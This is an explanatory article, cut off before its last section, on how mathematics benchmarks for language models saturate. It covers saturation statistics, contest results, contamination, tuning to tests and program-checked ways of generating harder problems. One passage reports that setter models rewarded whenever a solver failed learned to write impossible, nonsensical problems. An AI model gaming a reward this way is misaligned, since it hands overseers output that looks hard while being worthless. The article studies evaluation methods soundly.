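# Benchmark saturation and the automatic hardening of test problems with program-computed answers

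## What is a saturated benchmark, and how is saturation measured?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Benchmarks are the main public measure of progress for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the results influence decisions about which models to deploy and which need stronger safeguards. A benchmark is informative only while it has headroom, the gap between the best current scores and the highest attainable score. It is saturated when the best models all score near that maximum and their scores no longer distinguish them.

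Many of the mathematics tests once used to rank language models are now saturated. One response is to have a language model rewrite each old problem as a small program that generates new, sometimes harder versions and computes their answers. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to grade-school and competition problems. Whether a given test needs it depends on how saturation is defined, which is partly a statistical question.

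Research in this field often uses problems from GSM8K, MATH and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, which has about 8,500 grade-school word problems. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The AIME is a three-hour, 15-question exam that the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets for students who did very well in its earlier contests. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999.

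### Scores and sampling error

The usual score is accuracy, the share of problems on which a model's final answer matches the label, the answer on record as correct. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Researchers therefore often pose each problem several times. Cheng and colleagues report Avg@5, which is accuracy averaged over five independent attempts at each problem:

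Avg@5 = 100 × (correct answers) / (5 × number of problems)

A year's two AIME papers contain 30 problems, so Avg@5 rests on 150 answers, each worth two-thirds of a point.

Repeating the questions removes only some of the noise in a model's score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model's varying answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If the AIME's setters had picked 30 other problems of the same standard, each model would have scored a little differently, and repeating the original 30 cannot show by how much. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where a model's chances of success on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K attempts per question, the variance of the score falls to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its single-attempt value. Five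 attempts remove a little over half of the variance, and no number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds.

For a single attempt at each question, a short formula gives the standard error, the typical distance between a score on n problems and the accuracy the model would show on an endless supply of similar ones:

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

Here s is the score as a fraction. A model that scores 90% on 30 problems, the number in one year's AIME, has a standard error of 5.5 points. A model that scores 95% on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K has a standard error of 0.6 points. A model's true accuracy can easily be two standard errors above or below its score, so a lead of several points on one year's AIME may be due to chance.

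*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, changing only the random seed, and found that scores varied by up to 15%. Averaging over five runs reduces this variation, but the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two separate five-run averages may still differ on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

The formula also breaks down at the high scores typical of saturated tests. At a perfect score, s(1 − s) is zero, so the error bar has zero width, as if the model's true accuracy were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that error bars of this kind are usually too narrow on small tests, and recommend alternatives that still work for scores near 0% or 100%. Their Bayesian method puts the true accuracy of a model that solves 30 problems out of 30 between about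 89% and 99.9%. With 15 out of 15, the lower end drops to 79%.

The scores of top models can differ by very little. Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models on 14 problems from the second AIME paper of 2024. Seven models scored at least 90%, and the best four were within 1.4 points of one another. Each model attempted every problem five times, giving 70 answers, so 1.4 points is a difference of one answer.

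### Saturation, stagnation and human level

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level observed on the test. The paper applies this definition to 60 benchmarks.

When the top models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. The models may share a limitation, or the test may be too noisy or otherwise flawed. Stagnation can end, as it did on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, report that models' scores clustered there until new kinds of model scored clearly higher. On a saturated test, a better model has almost no room to score higher. In practice, as Akhtar and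 colleagues concede, stagnation and saturation can be hard to tell apart, because few benchmarks come with a reliable estimate of either their noise or their true ceiling. Wrong labels, for instance, can put the ceiling below 100%.

Models can reach human level on a benchmark without saturating it. If people average 80% on a test, models scoring 85% and 95% have both passed human level, but the test still shows which model is stronger. Akhtar and colleagues leave human level out of the definition of saturation for this reason, and because many benchmarks have no trustworthy human score.

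### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues built an index that measures saturation on a scale from 0 to 1, using only a public leaderboard. It compares the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the expected error in that gap.

1. Write the best score as s₁ and the fifth-best as s₅, both as fractions.
2. Replace the number of problems n with a smaller effective size, n_eff = n^0.5, the square root of n.
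3. Compute the standard error of the gap: SE_gap = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff ).
4. Divide the gap by its error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap.
5. The index is exp(−R²).

When the gap is much smaller than its error, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. As the gap grows, the index falls quickly. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low when the index is below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high from 0.9 up.

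If a test has 30 problems and the best model scores 98% and the fifth-best 95%, the effective size is √30, or about 5.5. The two products are 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, which add up to 0.0671. Dividing this sum by 5.5 and taking the square root gives an error of about 0.111, or 11 points. Dividing the 3-point gap between the models by this error gives an R of 0.27 and an index of about 0.93, which counts as very high saturation.

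With all 30 problems in place of the effective 5.5, the error shrinks to 4.7 points, R rises to 0.63, and the index drops to about 0.67, so the same scores now count as moderate saturation. Akhtar and colleagues took the square root of the test size for a practical reason. Their 60 benchmarks range from a few dozen problems to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest to dominate. But the square root has no deeper statistical justification, and its effect grows with the size of the test. Repeating the calculation at full size shows this for three of their worked cases: MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH; LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly refresh it; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions.

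| Test | Problems | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index with √n | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 30 | 3.0 | 0.93 (very high) | 0.67 (moderate) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.01 (very low) |

By default, the index treats MATH-500 as if it had 22 problems. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full test size instead of its square root, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same label. The order from most to least saturated barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore much more reliable for comparing how saturated two tests are than for deciding whether any one test is saturated.

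The labels are also stricter about saturation than an ordinary significance test. By the usual 95% standard, two scores count as indistinguishable until R exceeds 1.96, where the index is only 0.02. In the example with all 30 problems, the label is only "moderate" even though the first and fifth models are far from distinguishable. The shrinking error bar that Bowyer and colleagues criticise also lowers the index. If the two scores rise to 100% and 97%, with the gap unchanged, the default index falls from 0.93 to 0.84 although the models are closer to the ceiling.

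The index can also err in the other direction and overstate saturation. A leaderboard normally lists only one total per model, so the index has to treat two models' scores as if they came from separate exams. Models tend to fail the same questions, and comparing their answers question by question cancels much of that shared difficulty. For models that solve about half of the 164 coding problems in HumanEval, Wang reports that totals from single attempts must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing the results by question and averaging over many attempts lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Someone with the full results could therefore still rank models on some benchmarks that look saturated from their leaderboards.

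A more basic weakness of the index is that it treats the best score achieved so far as the ceiling and ignores how far that score is from 100%. If the best model in the example scored 5% and the fifth 2%, the products s(1 − s) would be the same as before and the index would again be 0.93, even though every model fails the test. LiveBench is a real example. Its index is 0.99 with scores of around 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation.

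Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to several kinds of benchmarks, and the results show why it should be read alongside the best score. Every highly saturated mathematics benchmark had a near-perfect best score. Nearly all the writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but most had best scores well below the maximum. Majumdar takes this as a sign that writing tasks are ambiguous in ways no model can resolve. That may be right, but noisy grading would produce the same pattern.

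### When saturation is good news

Saturation is sometimes the desired result. If a benchmark is sound and tests a clearly defined skill, then top models that all score near 100% have mastered that skill, and someone who needs a model for grade-school arithmetic can choose any of them. For this reason, Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. Saturation is a problem when scores converge because the test is too small or too easy to register differences that still exist, for example in how well models handle unfamiliar problems. Such a test can still weed out weak models, as the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, but it ranks the strong ones poorly.

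*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives direct evidence that models with equal scores can differ in ability. Researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere took problems that the three best models of one half-year had all solved. They collected newer models' correct solutions to these problems and tried to use them to predict how the newer models would do on harder problems. Accuracy couldn't distinguish the models because every solution was correct. But when a language model judged the solutions in pairs, the prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that assigned each new model the average ability of the older ones.

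Mathematics was one of the weaker subjects. When the researchers repeated the exercise on earlier periods, the judge's comparisons of mathematics solutions failed to beat the baseline in three of five half-years. Old solutions contain information that the scores don't capture, but in mathematics no one can yet extract it reliably, and a dependable ranking still requires problems that some of the best models get wrong.

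## Why has competition mathematics stopped separating the best models?

The best models used to get many school mathematics competition problems wrong. When MATH appeared in 2021, the strongest model in the original paper, GPT-2, solved 6.9% of the problems, according to records collected by Akhtar and colleagues. By the end of 2024, the leading models were close to the maximum score on both MATH and GSM8K. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models only on the 1,324 hardest problems in MATH's test set because models had not yet saturated those. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 99.2% on MATH-500.

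### The AIME, HMMT and the Olympiad

The AIME took a little longer to saturate. The median contestant solves four to six of its 15 problems, and in 2024 most models did worse than that. For its *AIME* leaderboard, Vals AI gave each model all 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 papers eight times, for 480 answers per model. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o got 14.0% of them right. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers), reached 71.5%, and o3 reached 85.3%. GPT-5 scored 93.4%, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 96.9%. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored slightly lower, at 96.7%.

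On 16 April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the AIME table with 98.13%, and twelve models scored at least 95.4%. The top model and the twelfth were 13 answers apart out of 480. The saturation index for this table is 0.97, or 0.78 at full test size, so the AIME, unlike MATH-500, counts as highly saturated on either calculation. Vals AI has archived the test as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

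Newer contests followed the same course, but faster. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on competitions soon after they take place. One is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is harder than the AIME. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, report that models from before September 2024 solved less than 10% of the February 2025 edition. Later in 2025, Grok 4 solved 92.5% of it, compared with 66.8% for the top 1% of human entrants. The paper warned that contests with numerical answers might be saturated by 2026.

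That forecast was right. In May 2026 the project's next paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), reported that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, and concluded that neither contest can still distinguish frontier models. Of the tests in the 2025 paper, MathArena now actively maintains only Project Euler, a growing collection of mathematical programming problems. A few weeks later, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed a perfect score for Claude Opus 4.8 on MathArena's AIME 2026 table, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 99.17%. MathArena poses each problem four times, so the two models differ by one answer out of 120.

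Contests that ask for full proofs kept separating the best models for longest. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved four, reaching silver-medal level, but it needed two to three days of computation (Popular Science, *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*). A year later systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five within the normal time limit and scored 35. In July 2026 dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

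Huawei announced a perfect score for its Celia system in the same week, and an American investor who gave the problems to four other leading models reported that each scored the full 42 points, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. The International Mathematical Olympiad is still extremely hard for people, but it can no longer rank models that all solve every problem.

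### Better reasoning

The obvious explanation is that the models have improved, and Vals AI's table contains good evidence for this. Several models in the table have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. Developers train models for this mode largely by rewarding correct final answers, and the models learn to try an approach, check it and start again if it fails. The table below compares models with thinking on and off. A token is a word or part of a word.

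| Model | Score without thinking | Score with thinking | Tokens per problem, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.3% | 44.6% | 1,660 and 26,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.5% | 76.3% | 1,560 and 19,810 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.8% | 84.6% | 3,420 and 11,420 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.9% | 95.4% | 1,310 and 17,740 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 49.8% | 51.5% | 17,530 and 16,900 |

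Thinking added about 20 points or more in four of the five cases. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote just as much with its thinking mode off, and its score hardly changed. Scores seem to depend on how much working a model does rather than on whether its thinking mode is on.

These comparisons hold the problems fixed, and the two modes draw on much the same training. If a model had simply memorised the AIME answers, it could have produced them without 17,000 tokens of working. (Long working might help a model recall a half-remembered solution, so the argument isn't airtight.)

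The scores without thinking also rose, from 22.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. This is weaker evidence of progress, because the newer model came out after both AIME papers had been on the internet for months, and its developers may have trained it on them.

A contest held after a model's release avoids this problem, because the model cannot have trained on it. One example is the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the proof contest for which the AIME is a qualifier. The best model available before USAMO 2025 scored just under 5% on it. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports USAMO 2026 scores of 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, both released in February 2026, a month before the contest. The exam has only six problems, and one year's may be easier than another's, but that is unlikely to account for a rise from 5% to 74%.

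### Familiar problems

Contamination means that benchmark problems or their solutions are in a model's training data. Outsiders can rarely check for it, because the leading laboratories don't publish that data. They can instead use the model's behaviour to infer familiarity, which is the part of a score that comes from earlier exposure to particular problems.

Balunovic and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. One year's exam may be easier than the other's, so they used human results to adjust for difficulty. For example, if the top 1% of contestants scored 84% in 2025 and 80% in 2024, a model that scored 84% in 2025 should score about 80% in 2024. If it scores 95% in 2024, the extra 15 points need another explanation.

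Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this measure predicted. QwQ-Preview-32B, an open model, scored nearly 60 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, probably because fewer training sets include that contest.

The method assumes that problems that are harder for people are harder for models to the same degree. If the 2024 AIME happened to suit language models, all of them would beat the prediction even if none had seen the problems before. That could account for part of a 10-point excess, but it does not explain why one model's excess was several times larger than the others'. The paper also uses "contamination" more broadly than most, to include developers' use of AIME 2024 scores to tune a model or choose between versions. The comparison can't separate that practice from memorisation of the problems.

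Older exams are even more exposed to contamination. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) starts with 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 and also reports results on a decontaminated subset of 80. The subset keeps two of the 30 problems from 2022 and four of the 30 from 2023, so it keeps 74 of the 75 later problems.

New contests can also include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 problems and found similar versions of eight from the AIME and one from HMMT. Most were easy enough that strong models would have solved them anyway, and the researchers concluded that they did not affect the overall results.

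Familiarity therefore inflated AIME 2024 scores, in some cases badly. But it can't be the main reason the best models now cluster at the top, because models do almost as well on the newest contests as on the old ones, and the IMO organisers gave companies the 2026 problems only after the human contestants had finished. Familiarity distorted comparisons most in 2024 and 2025, when scores had more room to rise and some models had seen more of the test than others.

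### Thirty problems a year

The AIME is also very short. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), part of a public collection of model tests, reports a single run of two small models. GPT-5 nano scored 76.7% (standard error 7.9 points) and GPT-5.4 nano scored 40.0% (standard error 9.1 points). The 37-point gap is about three times its standard error, so the AIME can still rank small models.

Few AIME problems are still difficult for strong models. Epoch AI sorted the 2025 contest problems by difficulty and found that several models already solved more than 95% of those up to question 13. The remaining room for improvement was in questions 14 and 15, a total of four problems across the year's two papers. GPT-5 scored 69% on those four, or 11 correct answers out of 16 with four attempts at each problem.

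GPT-5 solved each of the four problems at least once, so Epoch AI attributes its wrong answers to unreliability rather than a lack of ability. Epoch AI found much the same on the harder half of HMMT, where GPT-5 scored 78% and solved 14 of the 15 problems at least once. At this level, a contest measures how often a model fails on problems it can solve. That rate is worth knowing, but four problems are far too few to measure it well.

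MathArena pools contests to get around this. Across four contests totaling 130 problems, Balunovic and colleagues give GPT-5 an average of 91.3%, with a margin of error of 2.4 points. That margin is too narrow for ranking models in general, because it is calculated as if each of the 520 answers came from a different problem. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) poses each contest problem 50 times but counts problems, not answers, in its significance tests. Counting only the 130 problems would widen GPT-5's margin to as much as 4.9 points, and the next four models all scored within 3 points of GPT-5.

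Proof contests are even smaller. *Beyond Benchmarks* says they can track the field's progress but can't reliably compare models. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that once models could solve all but the hardest problem of the 2025 Olympiad, there was little room left to show gradual progress.

### Wrong labels

Wrong labels don't explain why the AIME stopped separating the best models. They can lower the highest score that a model answering correctly can get, but Claude Opus 4.8 matched the recorded answer in all 120 of its attempts at AIME 2026, so they can't be holding scores down there. On MATH-500, o3 scored 99.2%, missing about four problems, so wrong labels could have lowered its score by less than one percentage point.

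Grading mistakes are a more realistic worry. A program has to find the final answer in a model's text and decide whether it equals the label, even if one is a fraction and the other a decimal. MathArena has a language model check the program's verdicts, and people review every case where the two disagree (fewer than 1% of answers). Even so, one misread answer in 120 lowers a model's score by 0.8 points, which equals the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4.

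Faulty marking does less harm in competition mathematics than in other fields, because professional setters write the problems and every AIME answer is a single whole number. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The review found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

### Tuning to the test

A developer can raise a model's score on a benchmark without training on the benchmark's problems. If a team runs the AIME after every change to a model and keeps the changes that raise the score, the model gradually becomes better suited to the AIME. Some of the gain will be general skill, and some will be specific to short questions with numerical answers.

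Balunovic and colleagues had experts grade proofs written by models. In earlier evaluations, some models had put a whole proof inside the box meant for a final answer, or had assumed that every question required a numerical answer. This happened less often on the 2025 IMO, but Grok 4 still gave many very short responses, sometimes just an answer with no argument. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had scored within a point of each other on contests with numerical answers, but on the IMO GPT-5 scored 16 out of 42 and Grok 4 scored 5.

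It is hard to say how much of this gap comes from tuning, since writing proofs is a separate skill that Grok 4 may have lacked. The paper also found that models ranked in much the same order on the AIME, HMMT and a third contest, CMIMC, with correlations above 0.8. Heavy tuning to the AIME alone would have upset that order. But all three contests ask for final answers, so the agreement doesn't rule out tuning to that format. By 2026 the best models were also writing excellent proofs, and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on that year's USAMO, so the numerical scores reflected real ability even if tuning had affected them.

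### What sixty benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues looked for causes of saturation across many subjects, not only mathematics. They drew candidate benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers and from widely cited papers, kept the text-only ones with clear rules and a reasonably current leaderboard, and added others to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

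The study tested six common beliefs about what makes a benchmark last.

| Belief | Benchmarks compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Private test sets saturate more slowly | 4 private, 56 public | No significant difference |
| Open-ended answers last longer than multiple choice | 31 open, 28 closed | No meaningful difference |
| Tests without templates last longer | 46 without, 14 with | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
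| Multilingual tests last longer than English-only ones | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | Less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
| Human-written tests last longer than synthetic ones | Several types of author | Expert-written tests less saturated at similar ages; synthetic tests also low, but recent |
| Older and more popular tests saturate sooner | All 60 | Saturation rises with age; popularity adds little once age is included |

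When Akhtar and colleagues put all the properties into one statistical model, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older and smaller benchmarks were more saturated. They conclude that saturation comes mainly from long exposure to a fixed target and from tests too small to show the remaining differences between models. They advise designers not to rely on secrecy, answer format or templates to prevent it.

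The finding about private test sets is the weakest, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. About half of the 60 were saturated, so four chosen at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, a simple comparison of rates would have missed the usual 5% standard. The study therefore can't show that secrecy makes no difference. It is still reasonable to say that secrecy is not enough to prevent saturation, because hidden tests also get easier as models improve.

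The effect of age is also uncertain. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant by itself. Age stood out only in the joint model, which accounted for 88% of the variation in the index. That figure only measures how well a model with many variables fits the 60 benchmarks the researchers used to build it.

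A test from 2019 has had years to leak into training data, and developers have had years to tune their models to it. Models have also become much more capable in that time. All three processes make older tests more saturated, and the study's observational data can't separate their effects. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism, although they favour exposure as the explanation. In mathematics, the results on unseen contests point more towards capability.

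The link between test size and saturation is partly built into the index. With a best score of 98% and a fifth-best of 95%, as in the earlier example, the index falls from 0.93 at 30 problems to 0.48 at 3,000. Larger tests would therefore look less saturated even if size did not affect models' scores. They do measure small differences more precisely, but that follows from elementary statistics and doesn't depend on the survey.

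The sample may also leave out some of the most saturated benchmarks. It included only benchmarks with a current leaderboard, and testers stop updating leaderboards once a test is saturated, as Vals AI did with the AIME.

The result on templates is the most relevant one for tests that a program generates. These tests reuse a fixed pattern by design, and critics expect models to learn it quickly. The fourteen templated benchmarks show no clear sign that templates change how quickly a test saturates, but fourteen is too few to settle the question.

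### Which remedy fits which cause

If familiarity inflates a score, the remedy is to test the model on problems it can't have seen. These can come from a new contest or from a program that takes an old problem, the seed, and changes its numbers or wording while keeping the computation the same. Cheng and colleagues give an example of a model that solves a seed but fails a version changed in this way.

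New problems don't separate models that have already mastered problems of the same difficulty. AIME 2026 was a new exam, and within four months a model had scored 100% on it. A model that can really solve AIME problems will also solve next year's and any number of rewritten ones at the same level.

A larger test can separate models better, but ranking models near the ceiling takes a very large number of problems. Suppose that two models would solve 98% and 97% of an endless supply of AIME problems. If each model attempts every problem once and their scores are treated as independent, a one-point gap becomes significant at the usual 95% level only with about 1,900 problems. The AIME produces 30 problems a year, so it would take more than 60 years to supply that many.

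A harder test can separate those two models with far fewer problems. If they scored 60% and 50% on it, about 190 problems would be enough. But a harder test may not widen the gap, since problems that both models fail are as uninformative as problems that both solve. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes Apex, an attempt to find the right level of difficulty. In August 2025, Apex's makers picked 12 competition problems that four leading models had failed on every attempt. By May 2026, the best score on them was 80%.

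Finding such problems by hand is slow, and the supply of contests is limited. Cheng and colleagues instead had a model alter the computation in existing problems to make them harder. On problems from the second AIME paper of 2024, average accuracy fell from 84.9% on the originals to 58.6% on a selection of the hardened versions.

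## How can a program know the answer to a problem that models fail?

A harder problem is useful only if its label is right, and models can't reliably label problems that they get wrong. Some systems have a model attempt a new problem many times and use the most common answer as the label. On the hardest problems, that answer is often wrong.

But labelling a problem can be much easier than solving it. An author can compute the answer by brute force, choose the answer first and build the question around it, check the object a solver submits, or have software check a formal proof.

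### Computing the answer directly

Suppose five lamps stand in a ring, each lamp is red, green or blue, and no two neighbours may match. How many colourings are there? A program can go through all 3⁵ = 243 ways to colour the lamps, discard those with matching neighbours, and count the 30 that remain.

A person would try to reason out the count. Five lamps in a row can be coloured in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 ways. Some of these colourings have the same colour at both ends, which breaks the rule when the row closes into a ring. Merging the two matching end lamps turns each of these into a valid ring of four, so the number of five-lamp rings is 48 minus the number of four-lamp rings. In the same way, the number of four-lamp rings is 24 minus the number of three-lamp rings. There are 6 three-lamp rings, so there are 24 − 6 = 18 four-lamp rings and 48 − 18 = 30 five-lamp rings. The program uses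 none of this reasoning, and its author doesn't need to know it. The answer programs that Cheng and colleagues use also compute their labels directly, by search or by formula.

The count is exact for the question the code expresses, but the wording may express a different one. Someone who reasonably treats rotated versions of a colouring as the same will answer 6.

Direct computation also has to finish in the time available. A ring of 40 lamps has about 12 billion billion colourings, and checking a billion per second would take nearly 400 years. At that speed, the 300 seconds that Cheng and colleagues allow would be enough for 24 lamps. The step-by-step argument gives the answer for 40 lamps immediately (2⁴⁰ + 2), but a program could use it only if the author had already found it.

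Constraint solvers extend the range of problems a program can answer, because they can rule out large blocks of possibilities without checking each one. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them on 39 types of problem, including whether a given graph can be coloured with k colours. Its generator picks the sizes, a solver determines whether a solution exists, and a template turns the result into a question in English. When the researchers raised the sizes and added new problem types, the average score of ten leading models fell from 80.5% to 42.0%. Selection explains part of that fall, because the harder set includes only problems that at least one frontier model had failed.

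### Planting the answer

An author who chooses the answer first never has to search for it. Take the function F(x) = −sin(ln x)/x. The product rule gives its derivative:

f(x) = (sin(ln x) − cos(ln x)) / x²

The solver is then asked to integrate f. Differentiation follows fixed rules that always work, while integration often depends on spotting the right trick, so writing the problem is easier than solving it.

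The planted answer is certainly correct, but it may not be the only correct one. Adding any constant to F gives another valid answer, so a grader should differentiate the response instead of comparing it with F symbol by symbol. Planting doesn't guarantee that a problem is difficult, because the solver may find a shortcut. It also works only for problems that are easy to build from their answers. For example, it never produces e^(−x²) as a function to integrate, because no formula built from the standard functions has that derivative.

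The example comes from *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). Lai, Feng and colleagues trained a language model, the setter, to write such problems together with their answers. A second model, the solver, makes several attempts at each problem. Both start as copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with four billion parameters.

In earlier systems of this kind, the setter earned a reward whenever the solver failed. That encouraged nonsense, since no solver can answer an impossible question. Lai and colleagues added an independent check, which they call the verifier, and changed the reward:

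- If the check rejects the problem or its answer, the reward is 0.
- If the check accepts them, the reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate.

A valid problem that the solver gets right on two attempts out of ten therefore earns 0.8.

The check is exact for integrals. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, differentiates the proposed answer and compares the result with the function in the question. General mathematics has no equally exact test. Instead, a fixed filter removes malformed problems and near-copies, and a language model then judges whether each problem is well posed and its solution correct. DeepSeek V3.2 was the judge during the setter's training, and GPT-5.4 checked the problems later used to train the solver.

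The integral setter first learned to produce valid problems, then harder ones. Over the first 50 training steps, the share of valid problems rose from 30.6% to 65.2%, and the solver's success rate on them rose slightly, from 36.2% to 42.0%. By step 200, 75.5% of the problems were valid, and the solver's success rate on them had fallen to 17.6%.

By the third round of training, 8.7% of everything the setter wrote was a valid problem that the solver got wrong on every attempt. R-Zero, the main rival method, takes its labels from the solver's most common answer, so it can't correctly label a problem that the solver always gets wrong.

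Lai and colleagues then trained the solver on the new problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. The first two tests come from the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest, and the third from textbooks and online collections.

| Training method | Integration Bee, competition | Integration Bee, qualifier | Other integrals | General mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
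| None | 28.8 | 52.5 | 43.3 | 56.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 38.8 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 67.6 |
| R-Zero, third round | 30.5 | 62.0 | 51.0 | 65.8 |
| Lai and colleagues | 51.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 69.0 |

The new method beat standard reinforcement learning by 8 to 12 points with the exact check, but by only 1.4 points with the model-based check. More reliable labels may explain the difference, but the integral solver was also trained for three rounds and the general solver for only one.

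One of the paper's examples shows a weakness of the softer check. The seed problem is to find tan((A−B)/2) × tan(C/2) from two facts about a triangle with angles A, B and C and opposite sides a, b and c. By the law of tangents, this equals (a−b)/(a+b). The setter's "harder" version adds the condition a/13 = b/15, which follows from the two original facts and immediately gives the answer, (13−15)/(13+15) = −1/14. The new problem is valid, but it's easier than its seed for anyone who knows the law. Lai and colleagues list it as a challenge because Qwen3-4B-Base failed it on every sampled attempt.

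Difficulty here means difficulty for small models. The generated integrals were also hard for larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, but that is only weak evidence about frontier models. The formulas grew from an average of 24 symbols and operations in the first round to 44 in the third, so some of the added difficulty may come from keeping track of longer formulas.

### Checking a submitted object

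Some problems need no recorded answer. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) collects 126 competition problems in which the solver has to build something, such as a matrix or a colouring. In one, the solver must find a square matrix of rank 3 with zeros on the main diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. Rank 3 means that every row is a combination of the same three rows.

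One solution puts (i − j)² in row i and column j. For a 4 × 4 matrix this gives:

```
0  1  4  9
1  0  1  4
4  1  0  1
9  4  1  0
```

It works because (i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j², so every row is a combination of (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 9, 16). The checking program tests only the size, diagonal, signs and rank, so it contains none of this algebra. It accepts any matrix that passes. The original contest problem asked for the smallest possible rank, so a model could have guessed the answer, 3, without knowing how to build the matrix.

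The team read about 3,500 problems from 20 competitions to find suitable ones. They wrote a general solution for each problem they kept, which proved that the problem could be solved, and varied the numbers to make 475 versions. The best model at the time, o3-mini, solved 53.8% of the problems on average, but only 34.9% when a problem counted as solved only if the model solved every version of it.

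An accepted object meets the conditions in the code, but those conditions can be too weak. The rank test accepts any rank up to 3, so it accepts every 2 × 2 matrix. The team removed most such cases by hand. A valid object also doesn't show that the solver can explain why it works, or that no better one exists. The method can't be used for problems that ask for a proof that something is impossible, or for those where checking an object would take too long.

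A program can also score a construction when the best possible one is unknown. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) does this by comparing the construction with a reference. In one task, the solver builds the largest network it can in which each point has at most four links and any two points are at most five links apart. GPT-6 Astra built a valid network of 203 points. The published record is 364, so its score was 203/364, or 0.56. A network larger than the record would score above 1, so these problems still leave room for improvement after models reach the best human result.

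### Checking a formal proof
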